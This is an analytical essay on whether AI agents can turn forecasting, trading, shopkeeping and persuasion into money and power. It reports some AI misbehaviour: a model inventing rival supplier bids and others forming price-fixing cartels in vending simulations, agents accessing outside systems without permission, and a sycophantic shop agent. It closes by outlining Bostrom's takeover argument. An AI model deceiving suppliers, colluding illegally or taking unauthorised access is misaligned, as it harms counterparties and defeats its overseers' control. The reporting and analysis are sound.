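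Such inequality can arise without any difference in ability. Suppose 10,000 equally informed people each spend 1 cent on a contract that has a 1% chance of paying $1. About 100 make all the profit and the other 9,900 lose. Differences in stakes spread the results further. A French trader known as Théo reportedly made about $85 million on the 2024 US presidential election after betting tens of millions of dollars. He had paid for polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he thought some Trump supporters would not admit their own choice. Someone with the same idea but only $1,000 would have made a few thousand dollars at most and could not have paid for the polls. Théo's reasoning may have been excellent, but a single election can't show whether he was right or lucky.

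To separate skill from luck, researchers would need to check whether accounts that won in one period also won in the next, on different events and after adjusting for bet size.

### A forecast that attracted billions

Leopold Aschenbrenner quickly used a forecast to raise capital. In 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very rapid progress in AI. He then launched a hedge fund with the same name. He had no experience as a professional investor, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, but prominent technology investors gave him $100 million. The fund bet on companies that would supply the AI boom with chips, memory, data centres and electricity.

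The forecast brought him market access as well as money, because large banks lent to the fund. In July 2026, AI shares fell and the banks demanded repayment. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, says the fund sold about $20 billion of shares in 30 hours, many of them to the rival firm Citadel at a discount. The fund's assets fell from about $30 billion at the start of the month to about $8 billion. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* gives a higher peak of $45 billion, perhaps based on a different way of counting assets, and notes that some of the shares recovered right after the sale. The case resembles Long-Term Capital Management, except that this fund survived. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026)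 reports that it made a new $400 million bet within about a week.

BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) gives the fund's latest results, taken from a letter to its investors. The fund lost 65% after fees between July and September but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. These figures are consistent with the 439% gain that Aschenbrenner had reported for the first half of 2026, which would have turned $100 invested in January into $539 by the end of June and left about $189 by the end of September. An investor who joined on 1 July would have had $35 left from each $100. Days before the collapse, Aschenbrenner had asked investors to put in more money by 1 August.

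He deserves some credit for foresight, because he published the forecast before most of the spending on AI infrastructure took place, but that doesn't make him a skilled trader. Nearly all the fund's investments depended on the same prediction, so its returns are closer to the result of one large bet than of thousands of independent ones like Medallion's. Borrowing multiplied the gains and, later, the losses. Many other people were betting on new technologies in 2024, and few readers would have heard of him if AI shares had fallen that year.

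Aschenbrenner has since restructured the fund and promised investors that it will never again risk being wiped out, "even if we are totally wrong." A longer record under that rule would be a better measure of his ability, especially if some of the profits came from bets on something other than rising AI spending.

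## AI agents trading in live markets

An AI agent can forecast an event, choose a stake and place the order itself. Researchers can give several agents the same starting balance and tools. AI trading contests are therefore a fairly direct test of whether better prediction earns more money.

### Good forecasters, but seldom better than the price

Language models now do well against other forecasters. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the Belief-Logit-Forecaster leads ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions that nobody can answer yet. The system keeps a structured record of its beliefs about each question and combines several attempts. An AI system has also, for the first time, won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people enter too.

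Trading is harder for an AI than winning a forecasting tournament, because a trader has to find prices that are wrong, while a tournament entrant only has to be more accurate than the others. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared models with market prices on 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. Every two days in September 2026, they saved what four web search services returned for each open question. Once most of the events were over, they gave the models the saved results, without the market price, and asked for forecasts.

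The four models in the main comparison had average Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 on their last forecasts before each event. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The market price scored 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, scored 0.208. A blend that gave the price 80% of the weight and the models 20% scored 0.179, so including the models' forecasts did not improve on the price alone.

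Saving the search results in advance mattered a great deal. When Tao and colleagues repeated the searches for 60 questions after the events, one service's results effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of them, even when filtered for older pages. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 when forecasting from those results. A test on past events can therefore make a forecasting model look much better than it is. Hindsight also affected the AI analyst backtest, though less directly.

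Where the models forecast much worse than the market price, missing information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did, though Gemini itself made that diagnosis. In one striking example of misreading, every model read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships in a week, and the question required more than 225, yet three of them put the chance at 43% to 60%. The market put it at 6%.

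Gu and colleagues found five sets of AI forecasts that clearly beat the market. Their best performers included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Tao and colleagues mainly tested cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Access to prices may also have helped. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a model detected that market prices implied Dallas was more likely to get over 3 inches of rain than over 2 inches, which is impossible. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports that models perform best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and worst when traders are nearly certain.

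### Prediction Arena

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Arcada Labs, the company behind the benchmark, ran the test. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices, its positions and its recent results. It could search the web, keep notes and place orders, and no human overrode its decisions. The software blocked any trade that would put more than 15% of the account into one market.

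All six lost money. The figures for the second period below follow from the other two Kalshi columns.

| Model | Kalshi, 12 Jan–14 Feb | Kalshi, 15 Feb–9 Mar | Kalshi, all 57 days | Polymarket, 9 Feb–9 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
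| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | no trades |
| Average | −13.8% | −11.4% | −24.0% | −1.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a clear hierarchy among the models, but the order nearly reversed between the two periods. The two worst models of the first period lost the least in the second, while Claude and Grok 4.20 fell from near the top to the bottom. Some of the reversal may come from how much each model kept trading, but the rankings are still poor evidence that any model was a better trader than the others.

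The comparison between the two exchanges is also flawed, because it probably overstates the loss on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues give an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% for the four weeks when the models also traded on Polymarket. That would require the accounts to have averaged about $9,800 on 9 February and then lost roughly 12% in five days. But by then Gemini 3 Pro had been declining since its second day, and Grok 4.1 Fast had already had two of its worst sessions. The 22.6% is close to the average for all 57 days, so it probably includes losses from January. The loss for the shared weeks is probably nearer to the 11% in the table.

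Even an 11% loss is far worse than a 1.1% loss, but the agents also traded less on Polymarket, making 481 trades there in four weeks compared with 2,916 on Kalshi in eight. An account that stays mostly in cash can't lose much. The agents could also search all of Polymarket for opportunities, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 fixed series of contracts. The test doesn't show whether the smaller loss on Polymarket came from better choice of markets, smaller bets or prices that were easier to beat.

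The fixed list made the Kalshi contest largely a test of weather forecasting. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. An agent with a search tool has no obvious advantage over other traders who read the same public forecasts, so these losses may be weak evidence of how well agents would trade on politics or business.

The 15% limit kept any single bet from emptying an account, but an agent could still make several related bets, and six at the limit would commit 90% of the money. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, but on 11 February it lost 9% in about five hours when several related positions settled against it at once.

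### Alpha Arena and a currency test

The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known AI trading contests, called Alpha Arena. In the first, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of them lost money. ChatGPT did worst, losing 63%. Alibaba's Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%, although both had roughly doubled their money partway through. Together, the six accounts lost 28%.

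In a later round, eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four separate contests. In one contest, the models received updates on their rivals' performance, and in another they traded with high leverage. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts lost about a third of their money overall. Grok 4.20 had the best result. It made 158 trades in a contest where Qwen made 1,418.

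Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models need sophisticated supporting software and data to have any chance of making money. Nof1's business is a system for building trading agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. He may still be right, since the contests gave the models little of either.

The University of Hong Kong's business school has a less obvious commercial interest in the results of its own test. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues had ten models trade in live currency markets for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed did best, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had substantial losses. The models ranked differently in the first Alpha Arena, where DeepSeek made money and ChatGPT came last. The two tests used different model versions and markets, but luck could also explain the difference in rankings.

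### Thousands of accounts run by the same model

The largest record comes from DXRG, a laboratory that builds trading agents and the platforms they run on. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. The same model, Qwen3-235B, traded for every account for 21 days in a market of 12 memecoins, which are tokens that people buy mostly for fun or speculation. Owners could write instructions for the model and adjust five sliders, including risk and trade size.

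Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the typical account ended with about half its starting value. Yet the owners together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited. This could be because the larger accounts did much better than the typical one, or because owners took money out before the agents had traded it.

Every account ran the same model, so differences in profit came from the owners' choices, the money, the timing and luck. Owners who wrote concrete numerical instructions made a profit about four times as often as was typical. Of the 87 owners who used only the sliders, 41% made a profit, the highest share of any group. But the owners chose how to run their accounts, so some of the successful ones may simply have been more careful people.

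Copies of one model also tend to make the same trade. In one hour on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. Buyers who trade at the same time raise the price for each other, as the informed traders did in the extended version of Kyle's model. An owner who rents a popular model may therefore compete mainly with that model's other customers.

DXRG's second group of agents traded leveraged cryptocurrency contracts from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. In one week, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The simulated accounts left out the costs of price impact and of holding positions overnight, so real results would probably have been worse.

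Barton and colleagues conclude that the software around a model shapes its behaviour more than the model's own reasoning does. DXRG builds that software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, it reports losses, even though reporting profits would have served its interests even more.

### A replayed football season

In KellyBench, by contrast, Grady and colleagues replayed a football season that had already finished, so the agents' bets could not move the odds and no bookmaker could refuse them. General Reasoning, the company that ran the test, offers the benchmark through an online platform and argues that AI evaluation should rely more on such environments.

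Only 3 of the 25 runs were profitable, with gains of 21.5% to 34.1%, and each came from a different model. If General Reasoning had published only the best run for each of the five models, three of the models would have appeared to bet profitably. GPT-5.4's results ranged from a gain of 34.1% to a loss of 32.9% on the same matches at the same odds.

Some failures had little to do with predicting football. In eight runs, the agent declared the season over while matches remained. In 22 runs, it had no general method for newly promoted teams, even though one of them, Luton, had not played in the top division since 1992. The average loss was 11.1% in runs where the agent kept adapting as results came in and 70.0% in runs where it never adapted.

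These mistakes look correctable. Claude Opus 4.6's returns improved when Grady and colleagues gave it the experts' checklist for judging betting strategies, though giving it more than 30 research papers had not helped. The models could also have cheated by remembering the season's results. GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but then followed its statistical model as instructed.

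### Why the agents lost

The most basic cause was the lack of an edge. The models in KellyBench and *ForecastGym* were less accurate than the odds or prices they bet against. In share trading, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) likewise reports no run with statistically significant alpha, the return beyond what an investor would earn from general market movements. A simple trend-following rule made more than every agent. The agents identified the right kind of news, but too late to profit from it.

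*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Jackson Wang, 2026) tested five models at two moments when shares might be mispriced, just before 598 earnings announcements and just after 409 price falls on bad news. None of the models did better than buying every time. Bloomberg reports that in another firm's test, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. Such a forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

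The size of the agents' bets made their losses worse. In DXRG's second group, the typical position used 5x leverage in both calm and volatile markets, although prices moved nearly six times as much in the most volatile sixth of cases as in the calmest sixth. The exchange forcibly closed 3.2% of positions because their losses had grown too large, and these positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. Asking agents to state how far the price could move before a forced closure did not lead them to bet less.

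Elm Wealth (2026) found the same weakness when it had four AI systems play its news-trading game. Grok's average return was 4.46% a day, with a standard deviation of 34.8%, and it ended slightly below its starting balance on average. Typical growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, so Grok's was about −1.6% a day. If Grok had halved every bet, its typical growth would have been about +0.7% a day with the same predictions. The models may have remembered what markets did after some of the news.

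Wang and colleagues tested betting rules separately from forecasting. They built Raven-Agent, in which a language model estimates probabilities and ordinary code chooses the bets and their sizes. They then applied five betting rules to the same forecasts from Raven-Agent's earlier trading on Polymarket.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent edge | 58 | −10.7% |
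| The same total, with more on larger edges | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on edges above five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| A quarter of the Kelly stake on those trades, with limits | 42 | +15.9% |

The second rule did so badly because a large gap between forecast and price often means that the forecast is wrong. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, which also makes the 15.9% gain hard to trust. Quarter-Kelly staking also puts more money on larger gaps between forecast and price, so the result depends heavily on which 16 trades the checks removed. The gain was $131, in a test run by the system's own builders. On a larger set of 132 trades with equal stakes, the return was 5.9%, and the margin of error included a loss. The comparison is much stronger evidence that staking matters than that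 Raven-Agent works.

Fees and early exits can wipe out the profit from a real edge. Kalshi's fee, as Tao and colleagues apply it, is 0.07 × p × (1 − p), where p is the contract's price in dollars. This comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. An agent that buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 48 loses 2 cents on the price and about 3.5 cents in fees, or 11% of its stake. Holding the contract until it settles avoids the second fee and the lower selling price.

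Tao and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they simulated trades in which each model staked $1 whenever its forecast and the price differed by more than five percentage points. The models lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar if they held until settlement, and 11 to 14 cents if they sold at the next opportunity. Only some of the losses from early sales were statistically significant. Tao and colleagues attribute these losses partly to prices moving further away from the models' forecasts.

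In *Prediction Arena*, the agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and generally earned less on those than on the ones they held. DXRG's second group, by contrast, often waited too long. About 43% of its positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day, but half of those closed at a loss. Automatic exits at fixed gains and losses would have added 0.39 percentage points per position, but none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have made the group profitable.

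Overtrading does not fully explain the agents' losses. Qwen won the first Alpha Arena despite paying fees equal to 17% of its starting money. In *Prediction Arena*, the model with the fewest trades had the worst result. In DXRG's second group, fees made up about a third of the losses. Trading costs were much higher on DXRG's memecoin market, at 2.3% for each purchase or sale, so fifteen round trips with the whole account would have halved its value even if prices had not moved.

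### When better accuracy doesn't pay

In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. Training made the model more accurate but reduced its trading returns. It was rewarded for correct predictions regardless of how far the price moved. A trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on the tenth is right 90% of the time and still loses money.

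The price a trader pays can matter more than how often they pick the winner. In *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Della Vedova analysed 222 million trades and found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million. For example, a trader who pays 52 cents for a $1 contract that wins 51.3% of the time loses 0.7 cents on average, while one who pays 49 cents for a contract that wins half the time makes 1 cent.

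Della Vedova found that traders' accuracy was almost unrelated to their skill at getting a good price, and that the usual method of measurement creates a false negative relationship between the two. The result above therefore does not show that accurate traders earn less, though it is sometimes read that way. According to LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution*, Della Vedova counted an account as a bot if it made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, so the automated traders were not necessarily language models. Their profits probably came more from speed and patience with prices than from a better understanding of events.

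### How much a short contest can show

Most of these contests are too short to identify a good trader. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would be a good long-run record for a professional fund. It means that the fund's average yearly return above a safe investment equals the standard deviation of its yearly returns.

A trader's expected gain over a safe investment grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation of that gain grows only with the square root of time. Two weeks is 1/26 of a year, so a trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected two-week gain of only 1/√26, or about 0.2, standard deviations. If returns follow a bell curve, she does worse than the safe investment in 42% of two-week contests.

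| Length of contest | Chance of a loss with no skill | With a Sharpe ratio of 1 | With a Sharpe ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Six weeks | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| 57 days | 50% | 35% | 21% |
| One year | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Four years | 50% | 2% | close to 0% |

If she competes for two weeks against someone with no skill who takes similar but unrelated risks, she finishes ahead only about 55% of the time. The rankings in Alpha Arena and the Hong Kong test are therefore almost worthless as measures of ability. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that even a single year-long run was not enough to distinguish most models. Barton and colleagues found that shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn a small gain into a loss.

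Bloomberg cites a count by the blog Flat Circle in which at least one model made a profit in all 11 AI trading contests. This is weak evidence of skill, because among eight traders with no skill, no costs and unrelated bets, at least one would make a profit more than 99% of the time. The count's more informative finding is that the typical model was profitable in only two of the contests.

The widespread losses are harder to attribute to bad luck. If each of the 32 Alpha Arena results had an even chance of a profit, six or fewer would be profitable less than once in 3,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the models all traded similar shares in the same market conditions. In *Prediction Arena*, all six accounts lost value in both periods, over 700 settled positions, although many of those positions depended on the same weather. These agents probably had no edge large enough to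 cover their costs and mistakes, but how much they would lose in another season is much less certain.

Most of the agents are also out of date. Newer versions of four of the six models in *Prediction Arena* had appeared before its test ended, but three days of paper trading provided almost no evidence of how well they perform. The models in KellyBench and DXRG's memecoin market are old now too. Tao and colleagues' finding that models trail the price is the most current, and is statistically significant for every model they tested. But it covers one batch of questions, and the models had to work from search results someone else chose.

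Public contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone whose AI trading strategy starts to work will keep quiet about it, as Renaissance did with its methods. The public record would therefore look much the same even if a few private firms already had profitable agents.

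## AI agents running shops and persuading people

An AI that forecasts no better than the market might still make a profit running a shop. A trading agent beats the market only by finding a price that is wrong, but a shopkeeper can profit without anyone making a mistake. If she buys a can of soda for $1 and sells it for $2 to someone who would have paid $3, both are a dollar better off, and she can do the same the next day.

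But besides an account and money, a shop needs stock, premises, suppliers, customers, someone to carry boxes and a legal owner to sign for everything.

### Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a mini-fridge with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Under its published instructions, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but the starting balance is left blank. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

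The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost the most on metal cubes, which were popular with the staff and which it sold for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. On an item that costs $10 and sells for $12, such a discount turns a $2 profit into a $1 loss. Claudius agreed, announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days.

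Avoiding these mistakes did not require difficult reasoning. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes, so some of the loss may reflect a habit of pleasing people rather than a lack of cognitive ability. That habit is a weaker explanation for why Claude forgot a decision within days.

Anthropic's December report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. Losing weeks became rare, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The business was still tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales from its seven office vending machines at a little over $14,000.

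Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so the profits can't show how much each contributed. Several details suggest that the surrounding organisation mattered a great deal:

- Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made selling at a loss less likely.
- It could collect payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts this among the most useful changes.
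- Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from engraved metal cubes.

The laser is capital in the plainest sense. Some of the improvement also came from the customers, who grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Adding more AI agents did not always help. A second agent, Seymour Cash, was made chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message, Cash set a sales target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20 so far and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A separate agent that only designed and sold merchandise did better, perhaps because its job was clearly distinct.

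The shop remained easy to fool. Both agents were willing to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom tested the system, its agents started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A shop that depends on its customers behaving well is not very secure, although this test was harsher than most shops face because the reporters were trying to get free goods.

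### The same shop with different models

A simulation can isolate the model's contribution by keeping everything else the same. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

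| Model | Average final balance | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ±$1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ±$1,346 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the same company, each started with $500. Astra ended with about 31 times that amount, twice as much as GPT-5.5. The difference is good evidence that a better model can earn more from the same capital, at least in this market. Andon Labs attributes high scores to working steadily throughout the year and to getting goods cheaply, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

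Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the best score, which Astra achieved. Andon Labs calculated what a good strategy would earn, so the figure doesn't show that a real person working through the same emails would reach it.

The final balance also leaves out the cost of running the AI. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in a run. If a million tokens cost $10, a run would cost $600 to $1,000, which is more than the agent's starting balance. An agent that had to pay for its tokens from the first day might go bankrupt before its sales grew.

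The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. But its designers chose the formula for how demand responds to price, weather and season, and demand on a real street follows no such formula. Nobody in the simulation steals stock, sues or closes the agent's bank account, and the agent already has a site and permission to trade there.

The lack of consequences matters because some high scorers cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival supplier bids while reaching a score of $11,182. A real supplier might believe such a bluff once, then check the next one or stop dealing with the shop. In a version where several agents compete at one location, they can start price wars. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most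 runs. Such cartels would be illegal in most countries. The scores therefore probably reflect both business ability and a freedom to break rules that a real shop would not have for long.

### A shop on a real street

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, in April 2026. An agent called Luna, built on Claude models, had $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, set prices, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with the camera off. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the opening, Luna said it could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

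etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, the shop run by the AI agent Luna had taken in around $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 left. The AI itself also cost around $20,000. Some of Luna's decisions look poor, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

But much of the loss was determined before Luna sold anything, because the founders had signed a three-year lease. The rent was $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). If the goods cost half their sale price, the shop needed sales of $15,000 a month to cover the rent alone, and it was selling about $4,000. A very good human manager might have lost money there too, but Andon Labs did not run a human-managed shop for comparison.

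The published figures may also understate the loss. The balance fell from $100,000 to $60,000 despite $20,000 of sales, so the shop spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which leaves $2,500 for stock, wages and furniture, so Andon Labs has probably paid some of the bills from other funds.

Luna was also slow to act when one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the shop's policies. Human staff then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, says in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that Luna can do each task individually, but that making a profit may need "something more strategic."

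### What people supplied, and what an agent may own

In each of these tests, people or companies provided most of what the agent could not obtain by thinking.

| | Project Vend | Vending-Bench 2 | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | a starting balance; humans made the purchases | $500 of simulated money | $100,000 and a company card |
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | a simulated site for $2 a day | a shop that the founders leased |
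| Contracts | humans approved orders | simulated suppliers accepted emails | Andon Labs formally employed the staff |
| Deliveries and shelves | mostly Andon Labs staff | software tools | shop workers |
| Legal liability | the companies involved | none | Andon Labs, through a subsidiary |

The law makes some of this help unavoidable. An AI system is not a legal person in the United States or the European Union, so it cannot own money, hold a lease or be sued in its own name. Idaho and Utah have passed laws to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. US banks must verify the identity of whoever opens an account, and the only identity they can verify for an AI is that of the person or company behind it.

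Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an AI agent can form a binding contract for its owner even if no human reviewed the terms. The owner is usually also liable for the agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

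Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, let an agent spend a customer's money using a token that replaces the card number and works only within limits the customer has approved. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded on behalf of employees, one employee allowed an agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The money still belonged to the employee, and so, legally, would anything the agent bought.

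Two arrangements could weaken the owner's control. Software can hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and whoever has the key can move the money without asking a bank. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law might also allow a company with no human members whose founding agreement leaves every decision to software, though other scholars dispute this. A landlord or employee dealing with such a company would probably still want to know whom they could sue. AI agents can also get resources without buying them, as in 2026, when some reached outside computer systems without permission.

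### Persuading people who already have resources

An agent that can't own much might still get what it needs by persuading people who own more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how well AI systems persuade.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The best persuaders among the ordinary members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, while the other human persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters also chose the proposals and had about eight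 paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against a slowed-down AI | 43 | 0.0 |

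During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any stage of their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

The last row helps explain the AI's lead. Without limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to come from how much information the AI can produce, not from a deeper understanding of the audience. Readers were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

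In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average and those who talked with Claude gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

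This is direct evidence that skill with words can persuade people to give money. But Hackenburg and colleagues supplied both the money and the audience. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost about £2, more than nine times what the AI raised. A fundraiser outside the laboratory has to find people willing to read long messages from a stranger. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each, which is much more to ask for than part of a bonus that had just arrived. Canvassers might also do better in person, where typing speed doesn't matter.

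A single conversation can win a donation, but businesses and political movements need people who keep paying, and the effects in these experiments faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

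The donations went to a famous charity, so the experiment also doesn't show whether people would give money to an AI system or invest in its business, where they would have more reason to ask who was writing and why. A few capable investors or officials could matter more to the system than thousands of small donors, and those investors and officials can get advice before deciding.

Access to persuasive AI partly determines who gains from it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, but that large organisations may get the best systems first and already know how to reach an audience. If both sides of a campaign rent the same model, the supplier may gain the most influence, because it can decide which positions the model may be used to promote.

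## Strategic advantage between firms and states

An AI system that was far better than people at research, trade and persuasion might not need an owner to supply its money and permission, because it might get them for itself. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence*, a book first published in 2014. He considers whether such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The argument runs roughly as follows:

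1. Humans dominate other animals because of what their brains can do, since many animals are stronger.
2. A machine could come to exceed people by a wide margin in some important skill.
3. A system with one such skill can use it to build others. If it is very good at AI research, for instance, it can give itself social skills.
4. Those skills bring in the money, machines and allies that the system lacks at first.
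5. If this happens faster than rivals can respond, nobody can stop the system from getting what it wants.

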